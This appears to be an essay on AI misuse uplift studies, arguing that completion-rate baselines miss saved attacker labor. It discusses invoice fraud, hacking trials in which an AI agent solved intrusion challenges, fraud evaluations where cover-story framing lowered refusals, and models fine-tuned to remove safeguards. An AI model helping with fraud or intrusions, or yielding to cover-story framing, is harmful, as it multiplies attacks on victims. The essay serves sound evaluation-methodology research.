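# Uplift baselines and saved attacker labor: how a finding of "no uplift" can miss cheaper attacks

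## What an uplift baseline is and how it can miss saved labor

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In AI safety research, the participants usually stand in for attackers, such as fraudsters, hackers or people trying to make a pathogen. Researchers give the AI system to one group but not another, set both the same task and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, and write in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models.

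In a hypothetical study, 60 volunteers attempt a well-known fraud in which they pose as a supplier to a mock company and try to get an invoice paid into a new bank account. Thirty may use an AI model, and the other thirty have an internet search engine. Everyone gets up to 40 hours. In each group 15 people get the money, so the completion rate is 50 percent with or without AI, and the uplift, measured as the difference between the two rates, is zero. But the volunteers without AI spend an average of 20 hours each, while those with AI spend an average of one. At those rates, a fraudster working 40 hours a week could make two attempts a week without the model or 40 with it.

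Nothing went wrong in this trial. The researchers counted who got paid, and on that count the groups really were equal.

### The parts of an uplift study

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical uplift study in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, using an example from biology. A treatment group gets a frontier AI model, a control group gets only web search, and both try to complete specific steps of a protocol for synthesizing a pathogen. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that skill and motivation balance out and any remaining difference comes from the AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave AI tools to half of their 157 participants and recorded whether people completed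 a set of simulated attacks and how long they took.

Researchers must decide what the control group may use, and practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said this varies widely. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others give the control group human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed to studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a measured benefit is always a benefit over some earlier tool.

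The task matters too, because real attackers can choose among many routes and a trial can test only a few. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

Saved labor can show up in a completion score, but only when the time limit is tight enough to stop the slower group from finishing. With a generous limit, that group catches up and the difference disappears. If the invoice trial had allowed two hours instead of 40, most of the volunteers with AI would still have had time to finish, but almost none of the others would. The same people with the same model would then have shown an uplift of nearly 50 percentage points. Readers often cannot tell how tight the limit was. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, leave it unclear whether participants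 had a day or a week.

An uplift study also needs an outcome measure, the thing the researchers count. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people without AI cannot do the task at all, as a flag for a new capability. They argue that the ratio stays comparable whether performance is measured as accuracy, a quality score or items processed per minute.

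The invoice trial is a problem for that last claim, because a ratio has no units but still depends on which outcome we choose to measure. The ratio of completion rates is 50 percent over 50 percent, or 1. The ratio of successful frauds per hour of work is 0.5 over 0.025, or 20. Both ratios come from the same thirty people, model and task.

### Baseline, marginal risk and two kinds of uplift

Organizations disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of the conflicting usages. The research organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants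 in the comparison.

For judging misuse, the most useful definition of uplift is the difference AI access makes to an attacker's results, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools, people, time and money the attacker has without the AI under assessment. Paskov and colleagues use "control condition" for the comparison group inside one study and keep "baseline" for the reference point that lets people compare results across studies or over time. In a single trial, though, the control group is how researchers put the baseline into practice.

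Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the risk from tools that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, used the term in a debate about models whose weights anyone can download. They asked how much such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. The idea has since spread, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) documents that developers now variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each release only has to be about as risky as the last one, total risk can rise substantially without any single comparison looking alarming.

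According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of an uplift study, the difference between the groups' ability to complete tasks gives an indication of marginal risk. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it can miss saved labor. Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, and the completion rate is only one of the things that determine harm. In the invoice trial, the completion rate stayed the same while another factor changed twentyfold.

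*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls these two effects capability uplift and throughput uplift. Capability uplift enhances skills, so more actors can launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. Which one a model provides depends on who is using it. A model that writes convincing supplier emails in fluent German gives capability uplift to a fraudster who speaks no German and couldn't have written them before. It gives throughput uplift to a gang in Hamburg that has been writing such emails for years and can now produce more of them or write them faster.

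Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the primary risk of frontier AI in cybersecurity is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. After testing an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, they concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities. Models have improved enormously since, so that conclusion can't be used to judge how much capability uplift a current model provides. But it does show that a model can be useful to attackers well before they learn anything new from it.

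### Where saved labor enters expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm one would predict over some period, usually a year. For any given type of attack it has a simple form, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use as the starting point for comparing AI companies' risk limits:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

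The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the increase can come from more attempts, a higher chance of success, worse harm when an attack succeeds, or some combination of these.

Now put the invoice fraud into the formula. Suppose one fraudster works 2,000 hours a year, and each successful fraud costs the victim $5,000.

| | Without AI | With AI |
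|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt | 20 | 1 |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $250,000 | $5,000,000 |

A completion score estimates the chance of success, which is the same in both columns. The whole increase comes from the number of attempts. The trial could not have detected it because each volunteer made one attempt, as instructed. Researchers ordinarily fix the number of attempts in an uplift study's protocol. If they also recorded hours, readers still wouldn't know how many attacks real fraudsters would make, but they would at least have a basis for estimating it.

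The $5 million is close to a worst case. It assumes that the fraudster spends every saved hour on further attempts, that there are enough companies to defraud, and that the companies do not become harder to fool. It also assumes that human hours were the bottleneck, the step or resource that limits how many attacks an attacker can complete. If the bottleneck is instead finding bank accounts that can receive stolen money, eliminating the writing time may change very little.

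Saved labor can also affect the other two terms. A fraudster might spend the spare 19 hours making one attempt much better, which would raise the chance of success, or going after a richer company, which would raise the harm. Most of the effect is still likely to be on the number of attempts, since repeating the same attempt takes no new skill.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the number of attempts into how many actors attack and how often each of them attacks in a year. They also name the effects of AI separately. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, which is 1 in the invoice trial. "Volume uplift" is the increase in the number of attacks that attackers can launch. For the hypothetical fraudster, volume uplift is 20 when expressed as yearly attempts with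 AI divided by yearly attempts without it.

Murray and colleagues modeled nine types of cyberattack, and attempts per actor was not the largest driver of the change in risk in any of them. This suggests that the same people don't necessarily launch far more attacks when each one takes less work. The reasons given for the estimates included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks. These results deserve some weight, but probably not much, because most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts. In the one scenario where human experts also gave estimates, the language models often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of actors, by up to 70 percent. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative. Attempts per actor is also only part of attack volume, since attacks that take less work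 can draw in people who would not have bothered before.

### The 2018 forecast

The concern about saved labor is older than today's language models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to expand existing threats as well as introduce new ones. New threats were attacks that people could not practically carry out unaided, such as steering every drone in a swarm. Existing threats would expand if AI took over work that ordinarily needs human labor and expertise, because familiar attacks would become cheaper. More actors could then afford them, actors who already could would be able to attack much more often, and targets that used to be too much trouble would become worth attacking.

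Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, a scam that uses messages tailored to one person. The most advanced versions take a lot of skilled labor, because the attacker has to pick a valuable target, research that person's social and professional contacts, and write a plausible message. Ordinary phishers skip this work and make money by sending huge numbers of generic messages, nearly all of which fail. Attackers have therefore had to choose between quality and quantity. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to weaken that trade-off and make mass spear phishing possible.

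This forecast grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and was conditional on defenders failing to adapt. It included no measurements of how much labor AI would save or what attackers would do with the time. It does establish that whether AI can help someone carry out an attack at all was never the only question about misuse. An uplift study that scores only task completion tests for new capabilities and can easily miss the expansion of old ones.

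### When a score near zero is the right answer

Completion is still worth measuring. If almost nobody can produce a certain pathogen without expert help, and a single success could kill thousands of people, the urgent question is whether AI enables a novice to finish at all, which a completion score measures directly. Hours saved matter much more for crimes like invoice fraud, which plenty of people can already commit and which do their damage through repetition.

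Methodologists would call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a measured outcome captures what researchers want to know. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about measures such as speed, because AI can improve them without making people more skilled. That warning is sound for a study of skill, but a study of harm should include the attacker's hours in its results. A company that pays a fake $5,000 invoice loses the same amount whether or not the fraudster learned anything.

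A near-zero score may therefore be correct but show less than a reader assumes. In the invoice trial, access to the model did not raise the share of people who completed the fraud within 40 hours. Concluding that the model adds no risk of invoice fraud also requires assuming that fraudsters will make no more attempts when each one takes one hour instead of twenty. That could be true, for instance if fraudsters are limited by how many bank accounts they can use, but it needs separate evidence.

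## Choosing between a capability baseline and a labor baseline

A study of AI misuse can test whether AI lets people carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't, or measure how much work AI saves on an attack they could already carry out. Researchers need to choose between these before recruiting participants, because the choice affects who should take part, how much time they should get and what to record.

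A capability baseline measures only whether, or how often, people complete the task with and without AI. A labor baseline measures the human hours and money they spend per successful attack. In the invoice trial, half of the attempts succeeded both with and without AI, so the capability baseline shows no uplift. On the labor baseline, each successful fraud took 40 hours without AI and two hours with it, including time spent on failed attempts.

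### The case for a capability baseline

Misuse research needs a comparison because a model's answers can look alarming on their own. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) discusses a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers and the media took notice, but the exercise included no comparison with tools such as Google, so it couldn't show that the chatbot brought anyone closer to an attack.

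A capability baseline compares people who use the model with people who use only a search engine. If the search engine group does just as well, the danger existed before the model did, and it would be a mistake to blame AI for it or to hold back a useful model because of it.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this reasoning into six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and who is behind it, then works out how much of the harm already happens and how well existing defenses stop it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. In the first, automated searches for software flaws, they judged in February 2024 that open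 models added little risk, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders had them too. Models are far better at finding flaws today, but an analyst would still have to start by asking what attackers can do without them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) applies a similar test. It covers frontier AI frameworks, in which AI developers set out the extreme risks they will test for and how they will respond. The Forum says these frameworks are most useful for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search engines.

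Capability baselines are also practical, because researchers can directly observe whether people in a trial finish a task. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Researchers can observe hours too, but to estimate harm from the hours saved, they must also guess what attackers will do with them.

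A capability baseline fits rare and catastrophic attacks best. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a certain pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI halved the labor and twice as many people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.002 a year to 0.004. If AI instead raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number would rise to 0.2 a year. A study that timed failed attempts would not measure this larger increase.

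### The case for a labor baseline

The argument is much weaker for attacks that many people can already carry out. If the control group nearly always succeeds, AI can barely raise the completion rate. The number of attacks then depends largely on how many hours and how much money each one takes.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes this argument about hacking. Defenders have long relied on what it calls "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated intrusions take rare expertise and a lot of time, so attackers can pursue only so many targets at once. In its example, expert hackers mostly leave a 50-employee software company alone, even if its defenses are poor, because they have more valuable targets. If AI sufficiently reduces the expertise and time each intrusion takes, the company becomes worth attacking.

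Irregular also criticizes tests that focus on whether a model can complete a whole intrusion by itself. Intrusions consist of many steps, and a model that speeds up the slowest ones can make an operation cheaper even if a human still directs it.

Irregular sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in people taking this threat seriously. It also gives little evidence for its argument. The only test it describes in detail is an expert-level cryptography task from its own suite. It gives no figures for hours or cost per attack, with or without AI, and no count of small companies newly targeted by attackers. Attacker scarcity is a plausible hypothesis about where harm could come from, and measuring labor per success is one way to start testing it.

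There is a serious case against treating cheaper attacks as added risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that neither a 2023 analysis of AI-written spear phishing nor another of AI-written propaganda provided evidence of marginal risk. The propaganda analysis showed that AI made content cheaper to produce. But propagandists also have to distribute that content by maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought probably costs more than writing it. Email filters can catch phishing messages whether a human or a machine wrote them.

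This is a good objection to measuring labor per message, but a weaker one to measuring labor per successful attack. If filters block the quickly written emails, the number of successes doesn't rise, and each success still takes many hours. If distribution is most of the work, the total includes those hours, so saving writing time barely changes the result. The labor baseline goes wrong here only if researchers stop counting hours before the attack is finished.

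Kapoor and colleagues' second case suggests that marginal risk can depend on how much labor a model saves. People could make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before open image models existed. But Kapoor and colleagues judged that these models added considerable risk, because non-experts could now make such images much more easily and people had already produced vast numbers of them. A study that tested only whether a determined person could make one such image would have found no change.

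The Forum's phrase "similarly effective" doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness. The model in the invoice trial is exactly as effective as a search engine per attempt, but 20 times as effective per hour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has more helpful wording, under which an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere." A model that makes a familiar but expensive attack cheap would not meet that condition.

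### What the comparison group may use

Researchers have to decide which tools people without the new model may use, whichever outcome they measure. The main options are no AI, a search engine, the tools available in a fixed year, and the AI models already on the market.

A comparison with no AI suits estimates of yearly harm, because historical records can supply the starting point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this approach. Analysts lay out an attack scenario, then use past attack rates, case studies and expert review to estimate every quantity in it as it would be without language models. They then estimate what the models add. But recent records already include attackers who used AI, so the starting point has to come from older data or corrected newer data.

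*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that studies of biological, chemical and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search, either explicitly or implicitly. A search baseline is easy to arrange and reasonably close to what an amateur would do. But search engines now often show AI-written answers above the links, so researchers need to turn these off or report that they left them on.

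Fixing the baseline to one year keeps the comparison from changing over time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, as of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. The Forum sees drawbacks in fixed standards generally, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and a developer may struggle to keep to an old standard while competitors release models with weaker safeguards.

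A comparison with models already on the market shows only what a particular release changes. As of the same date, Microsoft counted open-weight models among the existing tools, and Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes that other frontier models did not. This comparison makes some sense for a release decision, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally useful one.

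But an equally capable model elsewhere doesn't guarantee that a release adds nothing. Williams and colleagues argue that when a developer weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's, total misuse risk stays level only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The comparison can also go out of date after release, because users can modify an open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially.

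### How small steps add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these options into two groups. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' policies don't consistently specify which one they use, and the difference between the two can be very large.

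Suppose five models come out one after another, and each cuts the time for an invoice fraud by about 45 percent.

| | Hours per attempt | Labor saving against the previous model | Labor saving against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 11 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Model 2 | 6 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Model 3 | 3.3 | 1.8 times | 6.1 times |
| Model 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
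| Model 5 | 1 | 1.8 times | 20 times |

Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that at least halves the labor of a known attack. The second model is the first to meet this threshold if the developer compares each model with no AI, but none of the five meets it if the developer compares each model with the previous one. The completion rate could stay at 50 percent throughout, and a capability baseline would then show no uplift in either comparison.

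*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a model released by mistake stays in the baseline for every later release.

Other industries compare new products with old ones without obvious trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of European transport regulation, which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The analogy is imperfect because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model often remains available alongside its predecessors. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor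 had caused more deaths.

The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risk-taking. Its argument is that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be just three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this arithmetic, and it is indeed wrong when the individual risks are large. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2 percent, and stopping one of them would reduce it only to 96 percent. This makes the post's underlying worry more convincing, because each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small while catastrophe was nearly certain.

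Marginal risk is still worth reporting, alongside a comparison with a fixed pre-AI reference. Comparing a new model with the best one already available informs the release decision, while comparing it with the pre-AI reference tracks the cumulative change.

The results should include absolute numbers as well as ratios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors marginal risk for threats that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. But it notes that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks. Likewise, a twentyfold saving matters much more for a crime that thousands of people commit than for one that hardly anyone attempts.

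### Who attacks, and for how long

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder. A novice starts with few rungs, while a criminal organization or a state may already have money, staff and equipment. AI can add some of the missing rungs, so the same model can help one attacker a lot and another very little. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each accomplish with and without a model.

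Few studies have the resources to test all four, and the choice of baseline narrows the options. A capability baseline requires participants who mostly fail without AI, because otherwise the completion rate has little room to rise. For a labor baseline, participants must succeed reasonably often without AI, because hours per success can't be calculated for a control group with no successes.

Skilled participants are harder to find than novices, and researchers can't reasonably recruit working criminals. For hacking, they can hire penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. The testers should have their usual equipment. Goldstein and Sastry describe possible comparisons ranging from a specialized software tool, to one person using such tools, to a large team using them. They argue that the right comparison depends on the concern. If the concern is that AI will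 carry out cyberattacks autonomously, they would compare it with human experts.

For an organized group, researchers should count every member's hours. CSIS writes that evaluations should measure how many people AI "removes from the workflow." If a gang of five uses AI to do the work of three members, and the remaining two make as many attempts as all five did, the human labor behind each fraud attempt drops by 60 percent, even though those two work the same hours as before.

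In some cases AI replaces nearly all the human labor. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies test the AI working alone, as well as people with and without AI, to separate real collaboration from cases where a person merely passes on the model's work. The AI-only condition is also useful for a labor baseline, because if the AI can finish alone, the human hours approach zero and the remaining cost is mostly computing.

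The saving a study finds also depends on how long a period of work it represents. Suppose a fraudster using AI spends 14 hours setting up prompts and templates and then one hour per attempt, while each attempt takes 20 hours without AI. A single attempt would take 15 hours with AI, a quarter less than without it. Over 100 attempts, the totals would be 114 hours with AI and 2,000 without, more than 17 times as long. That ratio is probably too high, because people without AI also get faster with practice. If their first attempt took 20 hours and each later one took 10, 100 attempts would take them 1,010 hours, about nine times as long as with AI.

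A few attempts per person in both groups would show how quickly the hours fall from one attempt to the next. Researchers could extrapolate from there without running a trial for a year. For an attack that someone would try only once, a single attempt is the right thing to study.

### Matching the baseline to the threat

Mass fraud is the clearest case for a labor baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks prioritize catastrophes that severely harm many people or cause tens of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud can cause that much damage only through volume, since even $10 billion would take two million successful frauds at $5,000 per victim.

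Organized groups also already know how to carry out ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Targeted intrusions into well-defended systems are harder to classify. Few people can manage one, so AI could make more people capable of it, but it could also let existing experts take on more targets. A study of such intrusions needs both baselines, and probably two groups of participants.

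Studies of biological attacks should use a capability baseline, but their participants shouldn't all be novices. CSIS argues that physical materials and laboratory work are still obstacles for novices, while AI may help a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider.

Researchers can log hours in any of these studies with little extra effort, but the main baseline still determines the design, as in the suggestions below. The tools listed in each suggestion exclude modern AI. A second comparison, against models already on the market, would show what the latest release adds.

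| Threat | Main baseline | Comparison tools | Participants and period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | Labor | Search and ordinary office software | People with some practice at the task; repeated attempts, scaled to a year | Many people can already do it, and the harm comes from repetition |
| Ransomware | Labor | Hacking tools that criminal groups had in a fixed year | A team of penetration testers; several complete operations, scaled to a year | Organized groups already do it, and cheaper operations could make smaller victims worth attacking |
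| Targeted intrusion | Both | Specialist hacking tools | Moderately skilled hackers for capability and experts for labor; one full operation for the first group, several for the second | AI could enable new attackers and also free up the few experts who can already do it |
| Biological attack | Capability | Search and scientific literature | Novices and trained biologists, on safe substitute tasks; one attempt with a generous time limit | Very few people can do it, and one success could be catastrophic |

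## Reading a finding of no uplift

A study that finds no significant uplift compares what people did with particular tools, on particular tasks, in a limited time. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether criminals will carry out more attacks once a model is available. Eight questions help readers judge how far the result generalizes.

1. What was the control condition? AI-written search answers can contaminate it, and people may also cheat. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected this to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. Either way, the measured uplift comes out too small.
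2. What was the outcome? Completion alone misses saved labor.
3. What was the time limit? A generous one can hide saved labor, as in the invoice trial.
4. How many targets did each participant attack? A test with one target leaves out whatever AI does for someone running many attacks at once.
5. Who supplied the labor? A person who asks a chatbot for advice still does most of the work. An AI agent, which runs commands and reacts to the results by itself, can take over nearly all of it.
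6. How much statistical power did the study have? Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80 or 90 percent.
7. Did the model refuse to help, and how did the researchers score refusals? A refusal says something about a model's safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.
8. How old were the models? A result from 2025 may describe systems that attackers have since stopped using.

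Hardly any study does well on all eight questions. A poor answer to one is rarely a reason to dismiss the study, but it does limit what a reader can conclude.

### Timing only the people who finish

RAND's hacking trial measured both completion and speed. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted to know how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of challenges that add up to a complete intrusion. Half could use AI chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

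Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion estimates and both speed estimates were statistically insignificant.

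An insignificant result means chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference that large, but the true effect could still be sizable. Suppose novices made up half of the 157 participants, or about 39 in each group, and their completion rate was 30 percent without AI and 48 percent with it. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from a 3-point drop to a 39-point rise. That range includes zero, but it also includes effects that would more than double the completion rate. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need roughly 110 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 18-point effect.

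The speed figures have another problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. They cover only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes. In a hypothetical trial, each group has ten people and an eight-hour limit, and everyone who fails uses all eight hours. Without AI, the two strongest people finish in four hours each. With AI, the two strongest finish in two hours each, and four weaker people also finish, in seven hours each.

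| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time of those who finish | 4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Total hours, including failures | 72 | 64 |
| Hours per success | 36 | 10.7 |

AI slowed nobody and cut the labor per success by 70 percent, but comparing only the people who finished makes it seem to slow people down. The error can also go the other way. If AI had confused most of the group, so that only one person finished, in two hours, finishers would look twice as fast with AI, even though the group would have spent 74 hours on a single success.

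In the RAND trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without. Some of the extra finishers were probably weaker than the rest, so the 2.2 figure is more likely to understate the labor saved than overstate it. That's only a guess, since the extra completions may be due to chance. Hours per success, as in the last row of the table, would be a better measure.

Refusals also slowed the AI group. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The speed figures therefore apply to chatbots with safeguards on. Someone using an equally capable model without safeguards would presumably have saved more time.

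AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A completion score for the whole chain doesn't reflect this help if the person gets stuck later. The help could still matter outside a trial, where people who would have given up in the first hour can come back the next day.

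### When an agent does the work

Four weeks after that trial came out, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), that makes the trial's completion result look very dated. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and they intervened only minimally, to deal with hung processes.

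The follow-up doesn't overturn the earlier trial, which tested people using 2025 chatbots. The follow-up used newer models and also had the AI do the work that participants had previously done themselves, so we can't separate the effects of these two changes from its results.

For the harder chains, the result is a clear case of capability uplift. Almost nobody in the trial could finish them in eight hours, and now anyone who can install Claude Code has a good chance of doing so. Some participants could already finish the easiest chain, so for them the agent mainly saves labor. The saving could be very large, because one person can supervise several agents. If each challenge took ten minutes of human attention, one person could complete 48 in an eight-hour day.

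There are good reasons not to read this as a forecast for real intrusions. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system that nobody is defending. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, who may have AI of their own. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Attacking an untouched system would have taken more time and money, at least in that instance.

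The follow-up describes models as of April 2026, and they have improved again since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute has built. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the phrase "major step change" in the title of its December 2026 post on AI's offensive cyber capability.

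Uplift trials are badly suited to keeping up with this. Researchers can rerun an automated benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but a trial needs a new group of people, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Another interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use a released model after a few years of practice. A trial directly measures only the first, but a release decision depends mostly on the second.

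### Scoring answers instead of running scams

For fraud, the UK AI Security Institute used a test with no human participants. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, questioned 14 models about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Each run used a fixed sequence of 12 prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. One version of the prompts openly stated a criminal purpose, while the other used a cover story, such as research for a security presentation. There were 20,088 evaluations across all models and settings.

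Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether a response contained material someone could use in a fraud, and "information access" measured how far it went beyond what a web search would provide. On actionability, 88.5 percent of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic information, and 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2 on information access. The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, equates the risk from most outputs with that of a basic internet search.

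That leaves 32.5 percent of responses with a score of 3 or more on information access. The rubric defines level 3 as structuring information "more efficiently than manual research," so by the institute's scale, about a third of the responses would have saved a fraudster some research time. The amount is unknown because the grades don't convert into hours.

The comparison with a search engine is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody carried out the searches. The grades rely on experts' judgment of what a fraudster could find online, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a real search baseline would strengthen their conclusions.

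Refusals affect this result much more than they affect RAND's. A model that could write an excellent scam script but refuses gets a 1, the lowest grade. Changing only the framing of the prompts from criminal to innocent raised predicted scores by an average of 0.86 points on actionability and 1.2 on information access. The models' knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the low scores are partly due to refusals.

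Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" versions, fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. They produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5 percent of responses, compared with 5.6 percent across all models. Both were small, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how useful a much stronger model would be if it refused as rarely.

An average over 14 models is a poor guide to what a fraudster would get, because fraudsters can pick the most helpful model, ask again when an answer is poor and reuse whatever works. For many scams, one good template is enough. If each response from an uncensored model had an independent 22.5 percent chance of being ready to use, five tries would produce at least one such response 72 percent of the time. Real responses aren't independent, though, since a model that fails on one prompt will often fail on a similar one.

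None of this measures whether a model would let someone run many scams at once. Mai and colleagues included prompts about scaling, but these only requested information, and the models never talked to a victim, let alone many at once. Much of the work in a romance scam is likely to be weeks of ordinary conversation. Suppose each victim takes 30 minutes of messaging a day, so a scammer can keep up with 16 victims in an eight-hour day. If a model writes the messages and the scammer spends three minutes per victim checking them, the scammer can keep up with 160. A grader scoring a single message would give it the same score in both cases.

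To test scale, researchers would have to give people a set of simulated victims, with and without access to a model, and record the human minutes spent per successful scam. The test should probably also cover voice and video, since Mai and colleagues tested only text and note that much reported AI-related fraud uses synthetic images and video.

### A null result next to an automated attack

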